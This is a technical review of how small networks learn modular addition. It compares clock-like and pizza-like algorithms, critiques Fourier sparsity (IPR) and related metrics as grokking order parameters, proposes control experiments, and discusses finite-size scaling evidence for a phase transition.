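In a perfect clock, pairs with the same sum have identical logits, so the sum share is 1. For logits of the form F(a − b) cos(w_k(a + b − c)), the sum share is the squared mean of F divided by the mean of F². In the squared family, F = 1 + ρ cos(w_k(a − b)) has mean 1 and mean square 1 + ρ²/2, so the sum share is

1/(1 + ρ²/2)

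It falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.89 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.67 at ρ = 1.

The standard pizza has F = |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|. The Fourier series of this function is

(2/π) [1 + (2/3) cos(w_k(a − b)) − (2/15) cos(2w_k(a − b)) + (2/35) cos(3w_k(a − b)) − …]

Averaging over a − b leaves only the constant 2/π, while the mean square of the whole function is ½. The sum share is therefore (4/π²)/(½) = 8/π², or about 0.81, so a perfect pizza shares about four fifths of its logit variance with a clock. Most of the remainder comes from the first cosine in the series, which also appears in the squared family.

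A high explained variance for the clock formula is therefore weak evidence for a clock unless one also fits the pizza formula. The clock formula's explained variance of 75% for Model A's isolated circles is on a different scale, because Zhong and colleagues standardised both sets of logits first. Their figure equals 2r − 1, where r is the correlation between the two sets, so the squared correlation is about 0.77, slightly below the ideal pizza's 0.81.

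The sum share has two advantages over measures that use only the correct logits. First, it doesn't depend on the number of frequencies. Waves of different frequencies in c are uncorrelated, so three pizza circles still have a sum share of 0.81, even though using several circles makes the correct logits much more even. Second, it includes the logits of wrong answers, which can contain a good part of the pizza's structure. Suppose a squared network uses all 29 frequencies of p = 59 with ρ = 1. The extra term then produces two false peaks in the logits, at c = 2a and c = 2b, each about half as high as the peak at the correct answer. The correct logit is 28.5 for every pair with a ≠ b and 58 when a = b, so it is constant over most of the table. But the sum share is still 0.67, because it takes the false peaks into account.

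These false peaks raise the highest wrong logit, which also explains why a network with the widest margin needs ρ = 0. In Gromov's plots of his hand-written network modulo 97, the output for the answer 6 has weak false peaks where 2a or 2b equals 6, because a finite number of random phases doesn't cancel them completely. In his plots of the network he trained by gradient descent, only the peaks at a + b = 6 are visible.

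Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, define a related measure for the hidden layer. Their Fourier fraction is the share of the neurons' activation energy, after removing the mean, that depends only on a + b. They point out that it is 2/5 even for the maximum-margin network, since squaring also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. This holds for any phases, so it is 2/5 for every ρ in the squared family. For single-frequency ReLU neurons it is about 0.11. In their 20 runs with ReLU at p = 31, it rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, close to the single-frequency value, as held-out accuracy climbed from zero to above 90%. The Fourier fraction is a good sign of learned structure, but like sparsity it doesn't indicate which kind of logits the network has.

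### What noise does to distance irrelevance

In the squared family without noise, the correct logit depends only on a − b for any ρ above zero. Distance irrelevance is therefore 0 at ρ = 0.01 just as it is at ρ = 1, and it is undefined at ρ = 0. A trained network has some residual noise, and the metric then depends on how ρ compares with that noise. If the noise is unrelated to a − b and has a standard deviation of s times the average correct logit, distance irrelevance is approximately

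s / √(s² + ρ²/2)

Noise of the same size in every logit changes the sum share to 1/(1 + ρ²/2 + 2s²).

| ρ | Noise s | Distance irrelevance | Sum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The networks in the first three rows have the same phases and nearly clock-like logits, but distance irrelevance would classify them as a clear pizza, a borderline case or a clear clock depending only on the noise. The sum share also falls as noise increases, but much less, and it separates the two values of ρ in every row.

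The "noise" in a real network can be systematic. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in Model B, its correct logits varied with a + b. They suspect that the network computes the sum almost perfectly but classifies it imperfectly without the other circles. Such variation raises distance irrelevance exactly as random noise does, but the sum share includes it in the clock-like signal.

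### Isolating circles in trained networks

The ideal calculations hold the frequencies and amplitudes fixed, but trained clocks and pizzas may differ in both. Zhong and colleagues tested how much each network relies on its separate circles by replacing the embedding with a few of its principal components. Each circle takes up two components, so keeping two components isolates one circle and keeping six leaves three.

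With one circle, Model A gave the right answer for 32.8% of all pairs, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of a − b. With six components, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B reached 100%. An ideal pizza algorithm with one circle would get every pair right, but by a small margin. For p = 59, the correct logit is 0.6% higher than those of the neighbouring answers on the circle, and the whole pattern shrinks for nearly opposite pairs. Small errors in the trained weights can therefore change the answer, and the other circles correct these errors.

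Model A also has three accompanying pizzas. Each belongs to a main circle of frequency k and has the frequency 2k. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so two points that are nearly opposite on the main circle are close together on the accompanying one. The midpoint on this second circle is cos(w_k(a − b)) times the point at the angle w_k(a + b). It already points in the direction of the sum, so the network doesn't need to double an angle. With a negative sign, its contribution to the logit for c is

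−cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This formula explained more than 97% of the variance in the logits when Zhong and colleagues isolated each accompanying circle. The circle contributes the extra term of the phase-alignment family with the opposite sign. This contribution helps the correct answer most when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, and counts against it when they are close. Adding it at strength g changes the bracket to 1 + (ρ − g) cos(w_k(a − b)), so a strong enough accompanying circle makes pizza-like logits clock-like.

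In Model A, the three accompanying circles had little effect on the predictions. Alone, they gave an accuracy of 16.7%, and removing them from the full network lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, or about 10 of the 3,481 pairs. This 99.7% seems to conflict with the 91.4% for the first six components, since both are supposed to describe the three main circles. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It may arise because keeping only six components deletes everything else in the embedding, whereas removing the accompanying circles leaves the remaining directions in place. The 91.4% would then include the loss of many weak components.

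Accompanying circles were more useful early in training. In a similar network trained for 600 epochs, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form to make up for the weak pairs, and that weight decay later reduces their role, although they stay visible in the embedding.

This affects the sparsity of the embedding. Model A's main circles have k = 17, 3 and 44, so the accompanying ones have frequencies equivalent to 25, 6 and 29. If all six were equally strong, the pooled IPR would be 0.17 instead of 0.33. A pizza could therefore look less sparse than a clock with only three circles. But a clock with six equally strong circles would also have an IPR of 0.17, and a pizza whose accompanying circles had vanished would have 0.33. The output weights are more informative, because an accompanying circle enters at 2k and contributes to the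 answer at k. A frequency that is strong in the embedding, missing from the neuron-to-logit map, and twice a key frequency is a good sign of an accompanying pizza.

### How ReLU neurons produce the pizza factor

*Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how a layer of ReLU neurons computes the pizza. It analyses transformers with constant attention at p = 59. (Its numbering of attention rates is the reverse of Zhong and colleagues', with 1 for constant attention.) Each neuron receives the average of the two inputs, which for a neuron with phase φ is

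cos(w_k(a − b)/2) cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)

The first factor is the same for every neuron of frequency k, and ReLU preserves its absolute value, so |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| multiplies the whole sum and becomes the pizza factor in the logits. If the two inputs had different phases, the factor would vary between neurons and would no longer be common to the whole sum.

The remaining sum has one term per neuron, ReLU(±cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(w_k c + 2φ). If the phases cover the circle evenly, this sum approximates the area under a curve, and each neuron contributes one narrow rectangle. For either sign, the exact area is (2/3) cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

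The account requires each neuron's output phase to be twice its input phase. In the main network, a straight-line fit to the phases at k = 12 matched this rule with an R² above 0.99, and neighbouring phases were 0.054 radians (about 3°) apart on average. The approximation error was 3% to 5% for the four key frequencies. Among 151 networks trained from different seeds, there were 100 in which each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. In those 100, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the key frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes how training can produce this pattern. In its equations, any mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase makes both phases rotate, and they stop once the mismatch is zero.

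The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the main network's logits and the pizza formula 86%, although this architecture was supposed to produce pizzas. The absolute-value half of ReLU gave the expected result on its own, with 99% for the pizza formula and 85% for the clock. The discrepancy comes from a small second component, at frequency 2k and with a phase of 2φ plus half a turn, in most neurons of frequency k. Its contribution to the logit is proportional to −cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the accompanying pizza also appears in the neurons.

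A second wave with only 18% of the main wave's amplitude is enough to cancel the first cosine in the series for |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, which raises the sum share from 0.81 to 0.99. This wave holds only 3% of the neuron's power and lowers its IPR from 1 to 0.94. With 80% of the cancellation, the clock formula would explain 98% of the variance and the pizza formula 89%, close to the paper's measurements. The second wave would then hold 2% of the power, consistent with the finding that the main frequency explains over 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs. So the more clock-like of two such networks would have a slightly lower neuron IPR, and ordinary training noise could easily hide the difference.

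The released clock, whose first layer forms a disc, may also have a second wave at 2k, which would make its logits less dependent on a − b without visibly disturbing the disc. However, the disc's two principal components explain more than 99% of the variance, so the second wave can have at most a tenth of the main amplitude. A wave of that size would cancel a little over half of the first cosine, and biases or attention would have to cancel the rest.

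### Readings for four cases

The table compares the measures for p = 59. The clock-like network (ρ = 0) and the pizza-like network (ρ = 1) both have three equal frequencies and neurons that square their inputs. The maximum-margin network uses all 29 frequencies. The pooled values for random weights assume 128 independent lists.

| Measure | Random weights | Clock-like | Pizza-like | Maximum margin |
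|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron IPR | 0.067 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled IPR | 0.035 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.034 |
| Pooled Gini, power | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Fourier fraction of the hidden layer | about 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Phase alignment ρ | near 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum share | about 0.01 | 1 | 0.67 (0.81 for the standard pizza) | 1 |
| Distance irrelevance | about 0.99 | undefined; about 0.99 with noise | 0 | undefined; about 0.99 with noise |

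None of the first four rows separates the clock-like network from the pizza-like one. Pooled sparsity doesn't separate random weights from the maximum-margin network either. Phase alignment and distance irrelevance separate the clock from the pizza but not from random weights, so they are only meaningful for a network already known to have learned the task. The sum share differs between the clock, the pizza and random weights, but a low sum share can also come from noise or too few neurons. The neuron IPR helps distinguish these causes from a pizza.

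### Networks that mix the two

Like the older metrics, a sum share for the whole network doesn't distinguish a hybrid from a network of intermediate circles. For example, a network with two clock-like circles and one circle with ρ = 1, all with equal power in the logits, has a sum share of (1 + 1 + 2/3)/3, or 8/9. This is the kind of hybrid that Zhong and colleagues expected near the boundary between the algorithms. A network of three intermediate circles, each with ρ = 0.5, has the same sum share.

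Computing both ρ and the sum share for each frequency separates these cases. The sum share at one frequency is found by taking the Fourier transform of the logits over c, keeping the sine and cosine coefficients at that frequency, and comparing pairs with the same sum, as before. The value for the whole network is the average of these results, weighted by each frequency's power in the logits. The grouping should use the output frequency because an accompanying pizza has frequency 2k in the embedding but acts on the logits at k. Grouping by the embedding frequency would separate it from the circle it corrects.

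Computing ρ involves grouping the neurons by their main frequency and weighting each one by its effect on the logits. With squared inputs, the weight is the squared input amplitude times the output amplitude. Weighting matters because many neurons can be almost inactive, and their phases would count fully in a plain average. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with ordinary backpropagation and the Adam optimiser, and about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer had outgoing weights below a tenth of the layer's average. The angle of the average is worth recording as well as its size, since phases that consistently differ by half a turn favour opposite pairs.

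ρ and the sum share need not agree. A frequency with ρ near 1 and a sum share of 0.67 to 0.81 uses the ordinary pizza algorithm. If ρ is near 1 but the sum share is above 0.95, the neurons respond to both inputs in the same way and something else corrects the logits. The next step is then to look for a weak component at 2k. Removing it and recomputing the sum share would show whether it is responsible.

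## Checking a sparsity measure against runs that never generalise

An order parameter for grokking has to stay low while a network has only memorised its training pairs. Many published Fourier sparsity curves come from runs that later generalise, so they can't show whether sparsity would also have risen in a run that failed. In the existing controls, neurons that memorise have a low inverse participation ratio (IPR), but the average IPR also rises in networks that never generalise. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, detected such a rise in all twelve of their failed runs. The measure's usefulness depends on how large the rise was, which they don't report.

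### How sparsity rises in successful runs

Gromov tracked the average inverse participation ratio (IPR) of a network with squared activations as it learned modular addition. The IPR rose slowly and linearly from the start of training, then faster as the network grokked. It kept rising quickly after test accuracy reached 100%, and levelled off only when the weights had become periodic. The curve therefore changes slope at grokking without jumping, and an IPR measured when test accuracy first reaches 100% underestimates the final value.

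*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* attributes the rise to two forces, the loss and weight decay. In its grokking experiment, ReLU networks learn addition modulo 23 from 75% of the pairs, with cross-entropy loss and a weight decay of 2.0. Training has three phases:

1. **Memorisation.** The loss dominates and the weights grow quickly. Every frequency in a neuron grows, but at different speeds, so the memorising network already contains a noisy version of the Fourier solution.
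2. **First generalisation phase.** The leading frequency keeps growing while weight decay shrinks the others, and the test loss drops sharply.
3. **Second generalisation phase.** From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and test accuracy creeps towards 100%.

The IPR can't distinguish the two forces, because it depends only on the ratios between the amplitudes of different frequencies. Suppose a neuron at p = 23 has one frequency with amplitude 3 and ten with amplitude 1, which gives an IPR of 0.25. If the loss doubles the leading amplitude, the IPR rises to 0.62. It rises by the same amount if the other ten amplitudes halve instead. The weights grow in the first case and shrink in the second, so measuring their size separates the two.

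Weight decay can't make a neuron sparse by itself, because it shrinks all of the neuron's weights by the same factor and leaves each frequency's share of the power unchanged. The weaker frequencies disappear only because the loss keeps restoring the leading one. If the training labels follow modular addition, the loss favours Fourier structure even while the network is memorising, so IPR should rise somewhat before generalisation. Random labels are a stricter test because they follow no such rule.

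### Memorising neurons inside generalising networks

The best evidence that memorisation goes with low sparsity is a pruning experiment by Doshi and colleagues. They trained networks of 500 neurons with squared activations on half of the modular addition table, with 35% of the training labels wrong. Neurons with a low inverse participation ratio (IPR) stored the wrong labels, while those with a high IPR generalised.

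With only low-IPR neurons pruned, overall training accuracy settled near 65%. A network that gave the true sum for every pair would get the same score, because 65% of the labels were correct. The pruned network had stopped reproducing the incorrect labels and applied the addition rule instead.

Weight decay had a similar effect during training. With a weight decay of 5, the histogram of neuron IPRs shifted towards higher values, and the network memorised only some of the wrong labels. With 15, almost no low-IPR neurons remained, and the network gave the true sum even for training pairs with wrong labels. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also shifted the histogram towards higher IPRs. In one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, the neurons connected to the input layer responded to weight decay in the same way.

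By contrast, batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activation, left the histogram almost unchanged in a separate comparison with 20% wrong labels. The network kept its low-IPR neurons but learned small scale factors for them, which reduced their effect on the answer. Two networks can therefore have the same average IPR even though one relies much less on memorised labels. A power-weighted average would reflect this difference only if the weights included these scale factors.

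All of these histograms come from networks that generalised to the test pairs. They show which neurons store wrong labels when other neurons have learned the rule. A network of only memorising neurons would probably have an IPR near the lower peak, but this needs to be measured directly. Doshi and colleagues describe a suitable regime, in which very high label corruption or very little training data leads to near-perfect training accuracy but chance-level test accuracy.

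### Twelve failed runs

Mehendale and Chopra trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. Fifteen MLPs, each with 128 neurons that square their input, learned from 35% of the addition table with mean-squared error. Five more MLPs of the same design learned from randomly permuted labels. The transformers learned from 30% of the table. Seven of them fitted their training pairs but didn't reach 95% test accuracy within 25,000 steps. One of these seven had the standard weight decay of 1.0, and the other six had 0.1 or 0.3.

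Mehendale and Chopra compute the inverse participation ratio (IPR) with a complex Fourier transform, so a pure wave scores 0.5 and unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03. To test the IPR as a warning signal, they recorded its values during an initial window of training and triggered an alarm when it later rose more than three standard deviations above the mean of those values. With windows of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the alarm went off in all five MLPs trained on random labels and all seven transformers that failed to generalise. They conclude that the IPR tracks the progress of training and can't be used to predict approaching generalisation.

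That conclusion holds for the alarm, but the alarm barely depends on the size of the rise. If the IPR follows a straight line without noise, the alarm goes off after about 1.4 times the length of the window, whatever the slope, because a steeper line also has a larger standard deviation. A rise from 0.020 to 0.021 would set it off just as a rise from 0.020 to 0.46 would, although only the larger rise would disqualify the IPR as an order parameter.

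Another result from the same experiments shows that an alarm is a poor guide to the final level. Mehendale and Chopra also applied the IPR formula to the singular values of the transformer's MLP input weights, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. With the two shorter windows, this alarm also went off in all seven failed runs. Failed and successful runs both set off the alarm, but they differed in the matrix's effective rank, which is the effective number of directions it acts along. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, it fell by only 15 to 23% in the failed runs, against about 60% in the successful ones. The final Fourier IPR may also differ between the two groups, even if its alarm goes off in both.

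### Why sparsity might rise without generalisation

The failed transformers were trained on true labels, so they may have learned part of the rule. Their final test accuracy ranged from 1.8 to 13.2%, compared with 1% for guessing. The slowest successful run took 21,000 of the allowed 25,000 steps to reach 95%, so some of the failed runs might have generalised with more time. A higher IPR in such a run could correctly reflect partial structure.

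A network can score above chance on test pairs without having learned any of the rule. Since a + b equals b + a, a network that treats its two inputs alike and memorises the answer for (a, b) also gets (b, a) right. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports that, during memorisation, its network answered the mirror images of training pairs correctly but failed on pairs that were new in both orders. When 30% of the table is used for training, about 30% of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. Accuracy on the remaining test pairs is a better measure of whether a failed run has learned anything general.

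Partial learning can't explain the alarms in the random-label MLPs, because random labels have no rule to learn. The constant term, which Mehendale and Chopra's formula includes, may explain them instead. The target outputs have the same average for every input, even with random labels, so training may favour a constant offset in the weights. In otherwise random weights, an offset with a tenth of a neuron's power raises the IPR from 0.020 to about 0.027, and one with a fifth raises it to 0.053, although neither offset contains a wave. Recomputing the IPR without the constant term would test this explanation.

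The random-label networks also didn't fully memorise their labels. Their training accuracy reached 90% after about 7,300 steps, then fell to 84% by the end. A wider network might memorise all of its labels and provide a cleaner comparison.

The transformer values need a different reference level as well. Mehendale and Chopra computed them for the 128 columns of the embedding, and a column usually mixes several frequencies. In their successful transformers, about four frequencies carried 90% of the embedding's power. If four equally strong circles mix at random in every column, the average IPR is only about 0.20, even though the embedding is perfectly ordered. The useful range for the embedding is therefore roughly 0.02 to 0.20, so a failed run with an IPR of 0.10 would be much closer to the ordered state than an MLP neuron with the same value.

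### The range among successful networks

Knowing the lowest value among successful networks makes a control value easier to judge. Mehendale and Chopra give final IPRs for several versions of their MLP, with five seeds each. The networks use mean-squared error and a quadratic activation unless the table lists another loss or activation.

| MLP version | Seeds reaching 95% test accuracy | Final IPR (pure wave = 0.5) |
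|---|---|---|
| Standard, weight decay 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 0.457 |
| No weight decay | 5 of 5 | 0.452 |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 0.476 |
| GELU activation (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 5 of 5 | 0.474 |
| ReLU activation | 5 of 5 | 0.332 |
| Cross-entropy, learning rate 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 0.324 |
| Cross-entropy, learning rate 0.003 | 5 of 5 | 0.292 |
| Cross-entropy, learning rate 0.001 | 1 of 5 (mean accuracy 93.7%) | 0.200 |

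A threshold of 0.4 would reject three versions in which every network generalised, and even the last version had mostly learned the rule. The IPR separates memorisation from generalisation by a wide margin in all of these cases if random-label networks end near 0.03, but not if they end near 0.2.

Weight decay made little difference with mean-squared error, although it is central to the three-phase account. The choice of loss may explain this. Mean-squared error requires exact output values, so stray frequencies still add to the loss after every prediction is correct. Cross-entropy mainly requires the correct answer to have the highest score, and its gradient shrinks once the network is confident, so removing stray frequencies depends more on weight decay.

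Without histograms, these averages don't show whether every neuron is moderately sparse or only some are pure waves. The ReLU value of 0.332 is almost exactly what perfect square waves would give on this scale, so it doesn't necessarily come from noise.

Pooling the spectrum across neurons would have hidden most of the change in the standard MLP. At step 10,000, when test accuracy was 37%, 90% of the first layer's power was spread over 40.8 frequencies on average. At step 20,000, when accuracy was perfect, the figure was still 38.2. A flat spectrum would need 44 of the 48 frequencies. The spectra of individual neurons became sparser while the pooled spectrum stayed broad, as expected for one-hot inputs.

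### Grokking and steady learning

An order parameter should reach a similar level whether a network generalises after a long delay or without one. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) tested this with one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained on 70% of the addition table modulo 113. They changed only the scale of the initial weights. Smaller initial weights led to steady learning, and larger ones led to grokking, which they defined as a delay longer than the time needed to fit the training data.

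The mean IPR was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning, and the neurons of both networks concentrated on single frequencies. Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that grokking and steady learning produce the same features. The final IPR therefore describes the solution but contains little information about how long the network took to find it.

These values aren't on the same scale as those in the table above, where a pure wave scores the maximum of 0.5. A mean of 0.53 exceeds that maximum, so the calculation may have counted sines and cosines separately or included the constant term. Comparing 0.43 with 0.53 is still informative if the same calculation produced both, but neither value should serve as a threshold for another study.

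The same experiments include a possible false negative. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained networks with very small initial weights and ten times the usual weight decay. These networks lost only 5% of their accuracy when 95% of the weights were removed, but their mean IPR was lower by nearly a factor of ten. They interpret this as a breakdown of the Fourier representation, and point out that the networks were close to failure, since a 30% larger weight decay prevented learning.

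An unweighted mean over neurons could show the same drop even if the Fourier solution had not broken down. If 5% of the neurons are pure waves and the rest are inactive with random leftover weights, the mean IPR at p = 113 is about 0.04, on a scale where a pure wave scores 0.5. Weighting the mean by each neuron's power would distinguish the two cases, because the weighted IPR would be high if the solution had survived in a few active neurons and low if it had broken down.

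### Checking that the waves serve addition

The IPR doesn't show whether a network uses its waves to add. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's Fourier fraction is more specific because it measures the share of activation energy that depends only on a + b. It is zero for a neuron whose weights for a and b have different frequencies, even if both sets of weights are pure waves.

The two measures also respond differently to a constant offset. Suppose a neuron squares its input, and a constant offset holds a tenth of the power in each input list. If both offsets have the same sign, the Fourier fraction falls from 0.40 to 0.23. Adding the same offset to random weights raises the IPR. If the IPR rises in a random-label network while the Fourier fraction stays low, the network hasn't formed waves that are useful for addition.

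However, the Fourier fraction has a narrower range than the IPR. It rose only about sixfold in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's ReLU networks, while the IPR of Mehendale and Chopra's standard MLPs ended at about twenty times the random level. A small rise in a memorising network would therefore take up more of the Fourier fraction's range, so the Fourier fraction needs random-label controls as much as the IPR does.

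### Whether the studies separated clocks from pizzas

None of the five studies (Gromov; Doshi and colleagues; Mehendale and Chopra; Manning-Coe and colleagues; and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*) reports sparsity separately for clock-like and pizza-like runs, though the weights in two of them give some indication.

The network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* adds the two inputs and applies one set of weights to the sum. Each neuron therefore has the same phase for both inputs, so the phase alignment ρ is 1 and the logits are pizza-like. In one MLP, Mehendale and Chopra found that the differences between the two input phases were close to uniform. This corresponds to a ρ near 0, and to clock-like logits if the neurons square their input. Neuron sparsity rose with generalisation in both designs, so the rise isn't limited to one algorithm. The sparsity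 levels can't be compared directly, because the networks differ in modulus, activation and loss.

The transformers are harder to classify, since learned attention can produce either kind of logits. Sorting them would require the sum share (the part of the logits' variance that depends only on a + b and the answer) or a similar measure. Only the successful runs need sorting, because a network that hasn't learned to add uses neither algorithm. One set of failed runs can therefore serve as the control for both groups if the architecture and training settings match.

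### Controls to run

- **Random labels.** Permute the training labels and keep the architecture, optimiser and number of steps the same. Use a network wide enough to fit all the labels, so that the control really does memorise.
- **True labels with too little data.** Gromov found that networks need a minimum share of the table to generalise, and that this share depends on the optimiser. Choose a value well below it, because grokking becomes extremely slow nearby and a late success can look like a failure.
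- **A rule that the network can't learn.** Gromov's networks never exceeded 1% test accuracy on a³ + ab² + b modulo p, even with 90% of the table for training. These labels follow an exact rule, so they test whether structured labels alone raise the IPR.
- **Longer failed runs.** Continue them well beyond the slowest successful run, and report test accuracy separately for pairs whose mirror image isn't in the training set.
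- **Levels on a common scale.** Publish the final IPR of every control next to the values for random weights and a pure wave. Remove the constant term, and include a power-weighted average and a histogram of the neurons.
- **A second measure.** Compute the Fourier fraction on the same networks to check whether any waves serve addition.
- **Separate results for clocks and pizzas.** Sort the successful runs by their logits, then compare the lowest IPR in each group with the highest IPR among the controls. A threshold can serve both algorithms only if it lies above every control and below both groups.

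## Testing whether the change is a phase transition

A sparsity measure that stays low in failed runs and ends high in successful ones separates two regimes, but testing whether the change between them is a phase transition requires networks of several sizes. Bi and colleagues ran such a test on modular addition, using a measure of the network's activations instead of its Fourier spectrum. They found evidence for a transition but did not resolve its type. Zhong and colleagues studied the change between clock-like and pizza-like networks at a single modulus, so their results can't show whether that change is a phase transition. Formulas and numbers without a named source are again direct calculations.

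### Why one size is not enough

Suppose the average order parameter over many runs rises steeply between training fractions of 0.35 and 0.45. Each run might change gradually over that range, or each might jump at a fraction that varies by seed, so that averaging smooths out the jumps. Looking at single runs at one size distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't show whether runs with different seeds would all jump at the same fraction at larger sizes.

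Finite-size scaling, the standard method in physics, examines the trend with size in five steps:

1. Choose a size variable that enlarges the system without turning it into a different kind of system.
2. Plot the order parameter against the control parameter for each size. At a transition, the curves get steeper as the size grows.
3. Compute the Binder cumulant (defined below) for each size. At a transition, its curves cross near one value of the control parameter.
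4. Measure how much the order parameter fluctuates between runs. The peak keeps growing with size at a transition and levels off in a crossover.
5. Near the crossing, look for two separate groups of runs. They would indicate a first-order transition, in which two states coexist.

The Binder cumulant of an order parameter m is

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets are averages over runs with the same settings. Doubling every m leaves U unchanged, so it depends on the shape of the distribution and not on its scale. At the critical point of a continuous transition, large systems of every size have the same shape, which is why the curves cross there.

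| Values of m across runs | U |
|---|---|
| All nearly equal and not zero | 0.67 |
| Bell curve centred on zero | 0 |
| Half the runs near zero, half at one high value | 0.33 |
| Four fifths near zero, one fifth at one high value | −0.67 |
| One peak at zero with an exponential tail | −1 |

In a magnet, U goes from 0 in the disordered state to 0.67 in the ordered one. For a quantity that is clearly positive in both regimes, U is near 0.67 in each and dips between them.

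### Thirteen primes and fifty seeds

Bi and colleagues use the modulus p as the system size because increasing it gives a larger version of the same task with the same architecture and optimiser, whereas widening or deepening the network would change the model. They use only primes, since a composite modulus would add subgroups to the task. Their network is a two-layer transformer with an embedding width of 128, and they warn that its capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger p.

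Their order parameter m is the spectral head-tail contrast, the log ratio of the activations' variance along the top five directions to the variance along all the others. They compute it from the activations just before the output layer on held-out pairs, and average each run's value over its last 40 checkpoints, which cover 1,000 training steps.

The main sweep for addition covers 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 seeds per condition, for a total of 6,500 runs. A denser sweep of 3,300 runs covers six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 training fractions from 0.36 to 0.46.

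| Result for addition | Main sweep | Dense sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction where the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of growing fluctuations | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The contrast rose more steeply at larger p, and the crossings showed no significant drift with size. To test whether the fluctuations keep growing with p or level off, Bi and colleagues fitted the peak heights with a power of p and with a curve that saturates as 1 − exp(−bp). They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), whose penalty for extra parameters does not affect the comparison because both formulas have two. The AIC differences of 11.4 and 16.8 correspond to likelihood ratios of about 300 and 4,400 in favour of the power law.

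The evidence on the type of transition is mixed. In the main sweep, the lowest U extrapolated to about zero, which weakly suggests a continuous transition. In the dense sweep, U became negative at the two largest primes, 307 and 397, which hints at a first-order transition. But the contrast across seeds had a single peak at those sizes, so Bi and colleagues leave the type unresolved. They also tried to estimate critical exponents, the powers that describe behaviour near a continuous transition. Their estimates of one exponent ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared, and they base no claim on them.

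The crossing point is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier summary of the main sweep, it was 0.411 for addition, 0.465 for subtraction and 0.431 for multiplication. Selecting the dominant group of crossings moved the addition value to 0.390, a shift nearly as large as the gap between the two sweeps.

### How strong the evidence is

The negative U is consistent with a single peak. In the table of example distributions, one ordered run in five gives U = −0.67, but a single peak with a long tail can give an even lower value. One of the two tests for separate groups requires similar numbers of runs on both sides of a gap, so it could miss a minority of one in five. The other, a smoothed histogram, would probably reveal such a group if it were well separated.

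Another problem is that U depends on where the order parameter has its zero. If a fifth of the runs have m = 5 and the rest have m = 0, U is −0.67. Adding 5 to every value raises U to 0.48, although the differences between runs are unchanged. Symmetry fixes the zero in a magnet, but the contrast is zero whenever the top five directions hold half the variance, and using the top four or six would move that point. Bi and colleagues found similar crossings using the top three, which is partly reassuring. Subtracting the average of m at each condition before computing U would remove the dependence.

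The growing fluctuations also need careful interpretation, because Bi and colleagues multiply the variance between runs by the number of seeds, which is always 50, whereas physicists multiply it by the size of the system. The variance alone shrinks with system size at an ordinary continuous transition and levels off at a quarter of the squared gap between the two states at a first-order transition. A variance that keeps growing therefore suggests that the gap widens with p. The gap can widen because a log ratio has no upper limit, and the curves for the largest primes shift upward as well as steepen. Dividing the variance by the squared gap between the low and high plateaus would separate the two effects.

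The saturating formula is also a weak alternative to the power law. Its value can at most double when p doubles, so the power law would fit better even for a crossover whose peak grew faster than that before levelling off. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this simple alternative. Their largest prime is 7.5 times their smallest, so the peak could still level off at larger sizes.

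Training stopped at 40,000 steps, so a run that would have generalised at step 60,000 counts as disordered. The delay before generalisation grows quickly as the training fraction falls, and the crossing point may therefore partly reflect the step limit. Repeating a few conditions with several times as many steps would show how far the crossing point moves.

Even with these reservations, steeper curves and a stable crossing at up to 13 sizes are much better evidence for a transition than a steep curve at p = 113 alone.

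### Fourier amplitudes or a head of five directions

Bi and colleagues avoid Fourier amplitudes because these presuppose a task-specific basis and a more explicit account of the circuit. This objection matters little for modular addition, where the right basis is known. A power-weighted average of the neurons' inverse participation ratios (IPRs) also has an upper limit of 1 for every p. However, because the average is bounded, it compresses differences between strongly ordered runs, which a log ratio preserves. Computing both measures on the same runs would show whether the crossing depends on which one is used.

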